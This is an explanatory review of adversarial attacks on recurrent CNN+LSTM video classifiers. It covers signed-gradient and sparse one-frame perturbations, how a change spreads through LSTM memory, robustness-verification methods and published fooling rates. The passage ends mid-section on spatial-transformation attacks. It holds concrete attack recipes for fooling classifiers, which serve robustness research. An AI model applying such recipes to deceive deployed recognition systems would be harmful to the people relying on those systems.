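# Adversarial Fooling of Recurrent Video Classifiers, and of People Who See Images Only Briefly

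## Image fooling, recurrent video classifiers and the question of carry-over

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence score. A video classifier does the same for a short clip, and its labels are mostly actions, such as "playing violin" or "high jump". Current classifiers of both kinds are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting a very large number of weights. Researchers have known since 2013 that it is possible to craft a picture that looks normal to people but makes an image classifier fail badly.

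It is less clear whether this weakness carries over to video. Many video classifiers process a clip frame by frame with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier frames. That memory might dilute the effect of an altered frame among many unaltered ones, or it might carry the effect into later frames. There is a similar question about people, who easily recognise altered images when they have time to look but may do worse when they see an image for only a fraction of a second.

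### Two ways to fool an image classifier

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed so that a model mislabels it while its true content stays the same. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe. Training a network means moving its weights so as to lower a cost J, a number that is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. The attacker leaves the weights alone and moves the pixels so as to raise the cost. The gradient of J with respect to the image x holds, for every pixel value, the rate at which the cost changes as that value changes. The attacker keeps only the sign of each rate and takes one step of size ε:

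x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the true label, and ε for the most that any pixel value can change. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives a targeted form, in which the attacker pushes the model towards a chosen wrong label t by computing the cost for t and subtracting the step. The attacker must then move any value outside the valid range of 0 to 255 back to the nearest end of that range, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls value-clipping. In the best-known demonstration, a change of about one unit on that scale made GoogLeNet, an image network from Google, label a panda a "gibbon".

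Such a small change works because many tiny effects add up. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of magnitude m. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εmn. A colour frame of 227 by 227 pixels holds 154,587 values, so changing each by one unit shifts the score by 154,587m. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically shifting it by about 393m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work on them. They listed LSTMs among the components that engineers deliberately make nearly linear so that they are easier to train. That is a reason to expect recurrent networks to be vulnerable, though the supporting experiments used still images.

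A fooling image looks meaningless to people, but a classifier labels it with high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced such images by evolutionary search and by following gradients, and reported 99.99% confidence for pictures that no person could recognise.

### From frames to a label

A CNN+LSTM classifier uses a convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes learned filters over a picture, to describe each frame. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) then combines the descriptions over time. Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues (2014) built the standard example, LRCN, in *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description*. Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) later chose this family for what they believed was the first adversarial attack on video classifiers, in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*.

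Before either network runs, software extracts frames from the clip, picks some of them and resizes them, as Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VICTOR*, describe for video recognition in general. This can leave few frames. Ng, Hausknecht and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond Short Snippets*, processed one per second. An attacker achieves nothing by altering a skipped frame, so "one frame" has to mean a frame that reaches the network.

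The CNN then turns each frame xₜ into a feature vector vₜ, a fixed-length list of numbers, using the same weights for every frame. In LRCN, the CNN was first trained to label 1.2 million still photographs from the ImageNet collection, so the front end of this video classifier is an adapted image classifier.

The LSTM takes the feature vectors in order. From one frame to the next it carries a hidden state h, which the rest of the classifier reads, and a memory cell c, which it keeps to itself. Both start at zero. At frame t the LSTM computes the following quantities, here in the version that Donahue and colleagues used:

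| Quantity | Equation | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W_vi vₜ + W_hi hₜ₋₁ + b_i) | How much new material enters the memory |
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W_vf vₜ + W_hf hₜ₋₁ + b_f) | How much of the old memory survives |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W_vo vₜ + W_ho hₜ₋₁ + b_o) | How much of the memory shows in the hidden state |
| Candidate | gₜ = tanh(W_vc vₜ + W_hc hₜ₋₁ + b_c) | The new material itself |
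| Memory cell | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ | Old memory plus new material |
| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) | What later steps can read |

The W matrices and b vectors are learned weights. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. When the forget gate is close to 1 and the input gate is close to 0, the memory carries over to the next frame almost unchanged. Because the current frame helps set all three gates, an altered frame can affect both what enters the memory and how much remains from earlier frames.

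LSTM designs differ. LRCN had 256 hidden units for ordinary colour frames, while Ng and colleagues stacked five LSTM layers of 512 memory cells each and also fed the memory cells into the gates. A result for one LSTM design may therefore not hold for another.

Finally a linear layer turns the hidden state into one score per class, zₜ = W_z hₜ + b_z. These scores are the logits. The softmax converts them into positive numbers that sum to one:

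P(class k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give softmax values of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the top logit to 10 raises that class's value above 0.999. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax values unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A high softmax value therefore means only that one class scored far above the others, not that the clip resembles that class.

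### Three readouts

The equations above produce a hidden state at every frame, but the classifier must assign a single label to the whole clip. The effect that a single altered frame can have depends largely on the readout, which is how the classifier gets from hidden states to a label.

With a last-state readout, the classifier uses only the softmax at the final frame. A change to an early frame therefore matters only to the extent that its effect remains in the memory at that point.

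LRCN computes a softmax for each frame, averages these over all frames, and picks the class with the highest mean. If the LSTM carried nothing forward, altering one frame in a 16-frame clip could change the average for any class by at most one sixteenth. To change it more, the alteration must also affect the predictions at later frames. Donahue and colleagues also averaged over overlapping 16-frame clips from each test video, starting a new clip every 8 frames. A 100-frame video yields 11 such clips, and each frame appears in at most two of them, so a one-frame attack on the whole video is much harder than one on a single clip.

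A classifier that pools features has no recurrence. It averages the feature vectors of all frames and classifies the average, so the order of the frames makes no difference and no memory carries an alteration from one frame to the next. Wei and colleagues used this method for comparison. Ng and colleagues found that networks with average pooling learned poorly, and they kept the largest value of each feature instead.

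Whether a classifier reads only the last state or combines all frames barely affects its accuracy on clean video. Ng and colleagues tried the last prediction, the maximum, the sum and a weighted sum that favoured later frames, and the four came within 1% of each other. Two classifiers can therefore have similar accuracy on clean video but be vulnerable to quite different attacks.

Recurrence added little accuracy in some of these early systems. On colour frames, LRCN reached 68.20% accuracy, against 67.37% for Donahue and colleagues' baseline, which classified each frame separately and averaged the scores. The difference varied widely between actions, from a gain of about 29 points for jumping rope to a loss of about 15 for knitting. Still, such a classifier must get much of its evidence from single frames, so a successful attack on it may exploit a weakness in the CNN rather than in the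 memory. Only a comparison with a non-recurrent version of the same network can show which is at fault.

Newer designs have largely displaced the CNN+LSTM classifier. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey of first-person video, lists CNNs with recurrent networks among three "classical" families that predate the transformer, a network that relates all parts of a clip to one another by attention. 3D convolutional networks, whose filters extend over time as well as over the picture, had become the dominant approach even before transformers arrived, according to *Effects of Different Attention Mechanisms Applied on 3D Models in Video Classification* (2026). *VCR-Bench* (2026), a robustness benchmark by Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, covers 30 models, including 3D convolutional networks and transformers but no CNN+LSTM classifier. Most direct tests of LSTM video classifiers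 are therefore historical and provide little evidence about the video systems people build today.

### How researchers describe and score an attack

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through the LSTM and the CNN back to the pixels. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights, but can submit many altered clips and watch how the output changes, or compute a perturbation on a different model and hope it transfers. A perturbation transfers if it works on a model or observer it was not computed for. A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that works on many different clips, so the attacker can prepare it in advance. A one-frame attack alters only one frame of a clip.

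The usual measure of an attack's success is the fooling rate, the share of attacked clips that the model mislabels. The usual limit on an attack is ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Here ε is on the 0 to 255 scale. Papers often divide by 255, so their "8/255" is an ε of 8 here.

Comparing fooling rates from different papers does not establish which classifier is weakest, partly because of the data used. Three collections of action clips recur in this literature: UCF101, HMDB51 and Kinetics-400. Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012), in *UCF101*, gathered clips that average 7.21 seconds and compared their collection with the older HMDB51. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, assembled the much larger Kinetics-400, with clips of about 10 seconds.

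| Dataset | Year | Classes | Clips | Footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 2011 | 51 | 6,766 | Films, YouTube and other web video |
| UCF101 | 2012 | 101 | 13,320 | About 2,500 YouTube videos |
| Kinetics-400 | 2017 | 400 | 306,245 | One YouTube video per clip |

An attack that succeeds with any wrong label has 50 possible labels on HMDB51 and 399 on Kinetics-400, where some classes are very similar ("dribbling basketball" and "dunking basketball"). Some labels counted as wrong also describe the clip correctly. Kay and colleagues point out that a clip may show someone texting while driving, and that it will probably carry only one of those labels although both are classes. Changing the prediction from one to the other would still count as a successful attack. Copies of Kinetics-400 also vary. Every class had at least 400 clips at release, but *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human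 Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) reports that the smallest had 303 by October 2020.

Papers also limit the attacker differently. In their main tests, Plinskiy and colleagues fixed ε at 8 for white-box attacks and allowed 20 iterations (repeated small gradient steps), or 200 for black-box attacks. Wei and colleagues did not fix ε. Their method penalises the size of the perturbation while searching for one that works, and they report the resulting average change per pixel. That average can be small over a whole clip even when one frame changes a lot, so it is not a substitute for ε.

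Papers also count successful attacks differently. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 clips correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 40 of those 80. Plinskiy and colleagues count only clips that the model labelled correctly before the attack, which gives a rate of 50%. Counting every clip that ends up mislabelled, including the 20 that were wrong from the start, gives 60%. Wei and colleagues define their rate as the percentage of adversarial videos that the model misclassifies, but this definition does not specify whether to count clips it already had wrong.

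Even with the same data and counting rule, the choice of attack can outweigh every other factor. In VCR-Bench, success rates averaged over the undefended models ranged from 9.6% for one attack to 93.0% for another. Fooling rates are useful mainly for comparisons within one paper, where the same people changed one thing and kept the rest constant.

### Five separate questions

Whether video classifiers "can be fooled like image classifiers" is several questions, and answering one does little to answer the others.

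1. Does altering all the frames of a clip make a CNN+LSTM classifier mislabel it? This gives the attacker the most freedom. Success would show that recurrence is no protection, but it would not show that harm passes from frame to frame, since every frame carries its own perturbation.

2. Is altering one frame enough? All the other frames still show the true action. The result depends on what the hidden state and memory cell carry forward, and on the readout.

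3. Does a perturbation made on an image model also work on video? The attacker never touches the video classifier, so everything rests on transfer. The shared ancestry of their CNNs gives some reason to expect it.

4. Do meaningless sequences receive confident labels? Such a sequence has no true label, so a fooling rate cannot be computed, and the measure has to be the confidence itself.

5. Do people make comparable mistakes when they see an image, or a run of images, for a fraction of a second? Nobody can compute a gradient through a human observer. Experimenters have to take their perturbations from models, which makes the experiment a transfer test with a person as the target.

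## How a change to one frame travels through a recurrent network

Suppose an attacker alters only frame 1 of a clip of T frames. The CNN processes each frame separately, so the effect can reach frame T only through the states that the recurrent network carries forward. For small changes, the chain rule gives the size of the effect at frame T.

### From frame 1 to frame T

A plain recurrent network has no gates and no separate memory cell. It computes

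hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U vₜ + b)

where W holds the recurrent weights and U the input weights. Let δh₁ be a small change in the hidden state at frame 1. At every later frame the matrix W multiplies the change, and the slope of tanh, which is 1 − hₜ², then scales each entry. Writing Dₜ for the diagonal matrix of these slopes gives

δh_T ≈ (D_T W)(D_T₋₁ W) … (D₂ W) δh₁

The slopes never exceed 1, and they approach 0 when a unit's value is close to −1 or 1. The weights can be any size, so a plain network can shrink or amplify the change. With a single hidden unit, a factor of 0.9 per step leaves 1.6% of the change after 39 steps, while a factor of 1.05 multiplies it by 6.7. The change can't grow indefinitely, because two hidden states can never differ by more than 2 in any entry.

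An LSTM has a more direct path. Its memory cell follows cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ. If the gates and the candidate at later frames stay as they were, then

δc_T = f_T ⊙ f_T₋₁ ⊙ … ⊙ f₂ ⊙ δc₁

This product contains no weight matrices or tanh slopes. Every forget gate is below 1, so the direct path can only shrink the change, though sometimes very slowly. In a 40-frame clip, a change to the first frame takes 39 steps to reach the last. With a forget gate of 0.98, the change halves roughly every 34 frames, and about 45.5% of it remains at the end (0.98³⁹). With a forget gate of 0.8, it halves roughly every three frames, and about 0.02% remains (0.8³⁹).

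Frame 1 can also change the memory only by a limited amount. The memory starts at zero, so c₁ equals i₁ ⊙ g₁, and each entry lies between −1 and 1. Even replacing the whole frame changes an entry by less than 2. By frame 40, the change remaining through the direct path is less than 0.91 with a forget gate of 0.98, and less than 0.0004 with a forget gate of 0.8. Forget gate values differ between memory entries, so an LSTM may lose some features within a few frames and keep others for the whole clip.

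This calculation leaves out the reaction of the gates. Each gate reads the previous hidden state, which already contains the change. The full expression for a small change is

δcₜ ≈ fₜ ⊙ δcₜ₋₁ + cₜ₋₁ ⊙ δfₜ + gₜ ⊙ δiₜ + iₜ ⊙ δgₜ

The second term matters most for an attacker, because a slightly lower forget gate also erases evidence from earlier, unaltered frames. A gate's sensitivity is f(1 − f), which is about 0.02 at a value of 0.98 and 0.16 at 0.8. The forget gates in the LSTM with the weaker direct path therefore react about eight times as strongly, and more than 0.02% of the change can reach frame 40. The extra terms can also cancel one another. Which happens depends on the trained weights, so finding the actual decay requires measuring it, as Wei and colleagues did.

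### How much one frame can move the final label

The simplest readout to analyse is that of a classifier without recurrence that averages the softmax values of all frames. Let pₜ(a) and pₜ(b) be the softmax values of classes a and b at frame t. The margin between the classes is

M = (1/T) Σₜ [pₜ(a) − pₜ(b)]

Each bracket lies between −1 and 1. An attacker who controls one frame can change only one bracket, so the margin shifts by at most 2/T, or 0.05 for 40 frames. If the winning class leads every other class by more than that, even replacing a whole frame cannot change the label. With k altered frames the limit is 2k/T, so an attacker must alter at least four of the 40 frames to overturn a margin of 0.18.

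Recurrence weakens this guarantee because an alteration at frame s can affect every output from s to T, so the limit becomes 2(T − s + 1)/T. With T = 40, the limit is still 0.05 for frame 40, but it is 0.5 for frame 31 and 1 for frame 21. Since 1 is the largest margin any clip can have, there is no guarantee for frame 21 or any earlier frame. LRCN averages its outputs in this way, so its guarantee holds only for the last few frames. A classifier that uses only the last state has no such guarantee for any frame, because its label depends on a single softmax.

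Even without the guarantee, an attack may still fail. If the forget gates erase the change quickly, it barely affects the later outputs. But how quickly they erase it depends on the weights and the clip, whereas the 2/T limit holds for every network of its kind.

Averaging the features before the softmax provides no comparable protection. If v̄ is the mean feature vector, the logits are W_z v̄ + b_z, and altering one frame by Δv shifts them by W_z Δv / T. Dividing by T reduces the shift, but Δv may be very large because many CNN features have no upper limit. The shift can be large even when the features are bounded. If there are 256 features between −1 and 1, and the weights for classes a and b differ by 0.5 on each feature, one frame out of 40 can move the difference between the two logits by 2/40 × 256 × 0.5 = 6.4. That multiplies the ratio of the two softmax values by about 600. When the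 averaged features come from an LSTM, the shift can be larger still, because the altered frame can change many of the T feature vectors at once.

### Unfolding the network to find the change

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked an LSTM that used this kind of averaging. A recurrent network contains a loop, and the chain rule needs a computation without loops, so they first unfolded the network into a chain of copies, one for each step, all with the same weights. A recurrent network that reads ten steps becomes a ten-layer network with a new input at each layer.

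The attacker can then compute the Jacobian, a table of rates of change:

J[i, j] = ∂y⁽ʲ⁾ / ∂x⁽ⁱ⁾

Each entry gives the rate at which output step j changes as input step i changes, and contains the same products of weights and slopes as the derivation above. For continuous inputs, such as pixels, the attacker can also apply Goodfellow and colleagues' signed gradient step, unmodified, to the unfolded network.

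Text is harder to alter because an attacker can only choose words that exist. Papernot and colleagues represented each of 10,000 dictionary words with 128 numbers. At a given position, they looked for the word whose difference from the current one best matched the signs in the Jacobian. They swapped it in and repeated this at other positions until the label changed.

Their LSTM classified film reviews as positive or negative. The attack changed the network's label for all 2,000 training reviews, replacing an average of 9.18 words per review out of an average length of 71.06. That is about 13%, equivalent to five frames in a 40-frame clip. Because the procedure could replace any number of words, this average is more informative than the 100% success rate. The network had been trained on these reviews and classified them all correctly before the attack, while its accuracy on new reviews was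 78.21%.

In one ten-word negative review, replacing the opening "I" with "Excellent" was enough to change the predicted label to positive. Averaging the LSTM's features therefore did not protect the label from a change to one word in ten. The comparison with video is loose, though, because the new word differs completely from the old one and makes the sentence ungrammatical. Papernot and colleagues left the grammar of such texts to future work.

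They also attacked a plain recurrent network that turned one sequence of numbers into another. It had learned from 100 artificial pairs of sequences, each ten steps long, in which an output depended strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. To alter the outputs at steps 5 and 8, the attack made large changes only at input steps 4 and 6. This clearly shows a change taking effect later, but it is a single example with no success rate, and a delay of two steps is much shorter than 39.

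### Computing the perturbation while the sequence arrives

An attacker who unfolds the network needs the whole sequence in advance, which is impossible with live video. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin, 2020) avoids this requirement by treating the attack as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system as it runs. The network's hidden state is the state of the system, and the perturbation is the input that steers it.

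The attacker chooses a function V that grows as the hidden state moves away from the region that gives the correct label. If h̃ is the hidden state of the attacked network and f its update rule, the perturbation at each step is

d = α · sign( (∇ₓ f)ᵀ ∇ₕV(h̃) )

where α sets the size. The formula needs only the current input and the current hidden state, so each step takes a constant amount of time and the total cost grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Earlier perturbations count only through their effect on h̃. The method is greedy, as it does whatever helps most at the present step. On one test signal, Deka and colleagues compared it with a perturbation that they optimised over the whole sequence, and both produced the wrong label with more than 94% confidence.

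Their theory asks when a damaging perturbation must exist. Let e be the gap between the attacked and the clean hidden state. In a continuous-time version of the network, the gap changes according to

de/dt = A e + B δ

Here A describes how the existing gap affects its own change through the recurrence, and B describes how the perturbation δ enters. The condition uses the matrix measure μ, which bounds how fast a system can grow. If μ(−A) is negative for all times and all gaps, some perturbation makes the two states move steadily apart. To compute that perturbation step by step, Deka and colleagues also assume that the input can always push the state in the direction of the gap. A plain network meets this assumption if the input and the hidden state have the same size and the input matrix has full rank.

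When the condition on A holds, the gap keeps widening even after the attacker stops, so the effect of changing one frame would grow. If μ(A) is always negative, the gap shrinks exponentially.

The condition is very demanding. In a plain tanh network it holds if every unit i satisfies

1/(1 − tanh² zᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} |Wᵢⱼ| < Wᵢᵢ

where zᵢ is the value that enters the unit's tanh. Each unit's weight to itself must exceed 1 plus the combined size of its weights from all the other units. Deka and colleagues ask for this at every hidden state with entries between −1 and 1, but no tanh network can satisfy it over that whole range. Set hᵢ to 1 or −1 and the other entries to 0. In at least one of the two cases zᵢ is as large as Wᵢᵢ in size, which makes the first term at least 1 + Wᵢᵢ², already more than Wᵢᵢ. The theorem can therefore apply only in parts of the range, where the units are far from their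 limits.

A perturbation can also move the hidden state without changing the label. Deka and colleagues note that misclassification requires a stronger condition, and a gap may grow in a direction that has little effect on the softmax output. Their upper limit on the gap is easier to use. It grows exponentially with the network's sensitivity to its previous state but only linearly with its sensitivity to the input, so someone who wants a robust network should restrain the recurrent weights first.

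In their experiments, the perturbation could change every time step. A plain recurrent network with 56 hidden units, which read images of handwritten digits row by row, fell from 96% accuracy to 61.34% with a pixel change of 0.05 and to 29.76% with a change of 0.1, which is an ε of about 26 if the pixels run from 0 to 1. Another network used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, to recognise six activities from motion sensors. The attack succeeded on every correctly classified recording of sitting and standing, but on only 20.97% of those of lying down. For an LSTM with 64 hidden units that classified film reviews, the paper gives examples of altered reviews but no success rate.

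### What researchers can prove

A failed attack does not show that a clip is safe, since a better attack might succeed. Verification aims to prove that no change within a given limit can alter the label. In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed was the first method to give such a guarantee for plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs.

The method encloses each curved function, such as tanh, between two straight lines that hold over the range of values that can occur. In an LSTM, where gates multiply other quantities, it uses planes instead of lines. It then works backwards from the output, combining these bounds into a lower and an upper limit for each logit. If the lower limit for the correct class exceeds the upper limits for all the others, no allowed change to the input can alter the label.

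For a plain network, each frame adds one term to these limits, equal to ε times the size of a product of recurrent weights, line slopes and input weights. The same kind of product carries a change from frame 1 to frame T, but with the exact slopes instead of the slopes of the enclosing lines. Ko and colleagues point out that the method can also handle changes to only some frames, so in principle it can certify a clip against a one-frame attack.

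Later work tightened the enclosing planes or exploited the order of the sequence. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) computes planes by linear programming from sampled points and adjusts them to the claim being proved. Planes that fit the samples may fail between them, so a strict proof has to correct for this. *STR-Cert* (2024) mentions the problem when it uses this approach for the LSTM layers of models that read text in images. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), a method for text called ARC stores the hidden states shared by altered sentences with the same beginning. Stored states can also be reused for video, because altering a clip at frame 20 leaves the states up to frame 19 unchanged.

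Long sequences remain the main obstacle because the enclosure at each step is slightly too wide and the recurrence feeds the excess into the next step, until the limits are too loose to prove anything. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) reduce this excess. When a unit's possible values lie on both sides of zero, they treat the negative and positive parts as separate cases, each with a tighter enclosure. In their worked example, the proof first fails because the correct class has a lower limit of 0.18 and a rival has an upper limit of 0.21. After one split, the correct class's lower limit is above the rival's upper limit in both cases (0.23 against 0.19, and 0.27 against 0.17), so the proof succeeds.

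Each setting was tested on 50 samples, and the permitted change was raised until the basic method failed to prove robustness. Splitting then recovered many of the failed proofs for short sequences but few for long ones. For an LSTM with 8 hidden units, it recovered 38 of 49 at two steps and 15 of 50 at seven steps. For plain tanh networks with 128 units and 45 steps, it recovered 1 of 50. A sample whose proof failed may still be robust.

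The permitted changes were small too. Lin and Hong limited the Euclidean length of the change at each step (the square root of the summed squares) to between 0.005 and 0.1. In one test, they cut small colour images into eight steps of 384 values each. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.1 spread evenly over a step alters each value by about 1.3 units on the 0 to 255 scale.

### Guarantees for whole video classifiers

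Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, examined a complete CNN+LSTM classifier that combined the image network VGG16 with one LSTM layer. It labelled UCF101 clips from one frame per second, or about seven frames for an average clip. Its reported test accuracy was 99.72%, far above LRCN's 68.20%, possibly because clips from the same YouTube video were in both the training and test sets. If so, the network would be unusually confident on the clips under test.

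Wu and Kwiatkowska measured changes in optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between neighbouring frames. They looked for the maximum safe radius, the distance to the nearest change in flow that alters the label. Their proof requires the network to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed constant times the change in its input. Given that constant, checking a fine enough grid of points also covers the points between them. The guarantee may not hold if the value used for the constant is too low.

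A gradient search found adversarial examples, which give an upper limit on the radius. A tree search that never overestimates the remaining distance gave a lower limit, below which every change is safe. For a hammer-throw clip, the lower limit was 52.95 and the upper limit was 5,670.31, a factor of 107 apart. For a floor-gymnastics clip, they were 146.61 and 2,100.45, a factor of 14 apart. The true radius could be anywhere between the two limits. Because these are distances in flow, they can't be converted into an ε for pixels.

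They also proved that brightening whole frames of the hammer-throw clip cannot change its classification if the change stays below a Euclidean distance of 548.68. Raising every colour value in two 224-by-224-pixel frames by one unit produces a change of that size. Computing the gradient took about 30 minutes per frame, and a single update of the lower limit could take hours once the search tree had grown.

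Recent work on verifying video classifiers has moved away from recurrent networks. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that represents a set of altered clips as the original clip plus weighted patterns of change, with limits on the weights. The tool passes this set through the network layer by layer and checks whether every output keeps the correct label. The set can allow every pixel in every frame to change by up to ε, and restricting the patterns to one frame would model a one-frame attack. The tool also supports recurrent networks, but its video method is for 3D convolutional networks, where the filters and their strides determine how far a change to one frame spreads.

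| Work | Network | Length | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Hong | Plain recurrent, 16 to 128 units | 8 to 45 steps | Euclidean length of 0.005 to 0.1 per step |
| Lin and Hong | LSTM, 4 to 32 units | 1 to 7 steps | Euclidean length of 0.005 to 0.1 per step |
| Wu and Kwiatkowska | VGG16 with one LSTM layer | One frame per second | Distance in optical flow: 52.95 and 146.61 for two clips |
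| Tumlin and colleagues | 3D convolutional, no recurrence | Fixed-length clips | Up to ε for every pixel in every frame |

LRCN, by comparison, has 256 LSTM units and a full CNN, and reads 16 frames at a time. None of the proofs in the table covers arbitrary pixel changes to the input of a recurrent classifier that large. Tumlin and colleagues also offer a statistical mode that runs the network on sampled inputs and works for any architecture. It gives a guarantee with a stated probability. This protects less against an attacker than a proof does, because an attacker searches for the rare changes that random sampling is likely to miss.

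## Experiments on recurrent video classifiers

Wei and colleagues tested how quickly a trained network's memory loses a change and how often altering one frame is enough to change the label, neither of which the formulas determine. They used 40-frame clips from UCF101 and recurrent classifiers that averaged over the frames to get the final label.

### Concentrating the change on a few frames

The attacker looks for a perturbation E, a set of pixel changes for every frame, that minimises

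λ‖E‖₂,₁ − log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the classifier gives to the true label. The first term penalises the size of the perturbation, with a weight set by λ. The second term, −log(1 − p), is very large when p is close to 1 and falls to zero as p does, so minimising it lowers the probability of the true label.

The ℓ₂,₁ norm measures the Euclidean length of the change within each frame and then adds up the lengths:

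‖E‖₂,₁ = Σₜ ‖Eₜ‖₂

The ℓ₂,₁ norm favors attacks that change few frames. A change of length 10 in a single frame has a norm of 10. Four frames that each change by a length of 5 have the same overall Euclidean length, √(4 × 25) = 10, but their ℓ₂,₁ norm is 20. An ordinary Euclidean norm does not favor changing fewer frames.

The attacker still can't tell in advance how many frames the search will alter, so Wei and colleagues added a temporal mask, a list with a 1 for each frame that may change and a 0 for each frame that must stay clean. Multiplying E by the mask removes every change to the clean frames. An attacker can also minimise the same expression over many training clips to obtain a universal perturbation, or rewrite it to target a chosen wrong label. The published fooling rates are all for attacks that accept any wrong label.

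### From forty altered frames to one

In the main test, the altered frames were always the first ones in the clip:

| Altered frames out of 40 | Fooling rate | Mean absolute perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

Altering one frame was therefore enough for well over half of the clips, although the other 39 frames still showed the true action. That frame had to change more than each frame did when all 40 could change. How much more is unclear, because Wei and colleagues don't specify whether their mean change of 1.93 covers the whole clip or only the altered frames. Assuming a 0 to 255 scale, the altered frame changed by about two units per pixel value if the mean covers only that frame, or by about 77 units, which would be easy to see, if it covers the whole clip. They judged the altered frames to look the same as the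 originals, which fits the smaller figure, but did not test this on viewers.

Four example clips show how the effect spreads. With no mask, the search put most of the change early in the clip and almost none in the last few frames, yet the network mislabeled every frame. Wei and colleagues then allowed changes only in the first eight frames. In three of the clips, the network still mislabeled all 32 clean frames. In the fourth, it mislabeled the first 28 clean frames and labeled the last four correctly. In an LSTM with forget gates of 0.8, only about 0.2% of a change would remain on the direct path after 28 frames, so that path alone could hardly explain the late errors. Either the memory kept some features for much longer, or the gates reacted to the change and helped preserve its effect.

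Altering the first frame favours the attacker, because the change can affect every later output. The 59.7% fooling rate may therefore not hold for other frames. In the version presented at AAAI in 2019, Wei and colleagues added four example clips in which they altered randomly chosen frames. All four attacks succeeded, but the paper gives no overall fooling rate for such attacks.

The conference version reports the same fooling rates. Neither version gives the number of clips attacked, but the percentages in the comparison of networks below require at least 62, 69, 66 and 63 clips. The UCF101 test set has more than 3,000. If the one-frame test used about 65 clips, the 95% margin of error on its 59.7% result is about 12 percentage points in either direction.

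### Whether memory makes a network easier to fool

One step of the search took 2.853 seconds when all 40 frames could change and 0.0947 seconds when only one could. Wei and colleagues therefore devised a faster attack that computes a perturbation for only the first part of a clip, 20 frames by default, and then rejoins the altered frames to the unaltered remainder. They also switched to the ordinary Euclidean norm, because the ℓ₂,₁ norm would concentrate the change within those 20 frames and leave less of it to carry over into the rest.

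With this attack they compared three recurrent networks and a version of the classifier that had no recurrent layer and averaged over the frames instead. Each column of the table gives the network for which they computed the perturbation, and each row gives the network they tried it on:

| Tried on | Computed on plain recurrent | Computed on LSTM | Computed on GRU | Computed on pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
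| Plain recurrent | 95.2% | 84.1% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| LSTM | 95.2% | 100% | 92.4% | 96.8% |
| GRU | 95.2% | 97.1% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Pooling | 71.0% | 76.8% | 66.7% | 87.3% |

Perturbations from other networks fooled the LSTM and the GRU more often than the plain recurrent network, and the pooling network least often. Wei and colleagues concluded that long memory helps a perturbation spread, which makes LSTMs and GRUs easier to attack.

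The pooling network has no recurrence, so comparing it with the LSTM helps separate the CNN's weakness from the memory's. With half the frames altered, a white-box attack succeeded on 87.3% of clips for the pooling network and 100% for the LSTM. Most of the damage therefore doesn't require memory, and recurrence adds about 13 percentage points. Recurrence would presumably matter much more with one altered frame, but the paper gives no one-frame result for the pooling network.

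The evidence that an LSTM is easier to fool than a plain recurrent network is weaker. The white-box rates of 100% for the LSTM and 95.2% for the plain network would correspond to 69 of 69 clips and 59 of 62, a difference of three failed attacks. If three failures fell at random among those 131 clips, all three would be in the plain network's group about 10% of the time. Perturbations computed on the pooling network give a fairer comparison because they favour neither recurrent network. If the test used 63 clips, the smallest number consistent with the reported rates, these perturbations fooled the LSTM on 61 and the plain network on 53.

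That supports the claim for these networks and for 20 altered frames. It doesn't establish that longer memory is the reason, because Wei and colleagues didn't measure how long each network retained a change. They also didn't report how accurate the networks were on clean video.

Their universal perturbation fooled the network on every training clip and on 95.2% of test clips.

### Small shifts and a search for the best frame

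*Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepSAVA, an attack that adds noise to a frame's pixel values, as earlier attacks did, and also moves pixels slightly. Each position in the altered frame takes its colour from a nearby position in the original, and the attacker uses gradients to choose the size and direction of each move.

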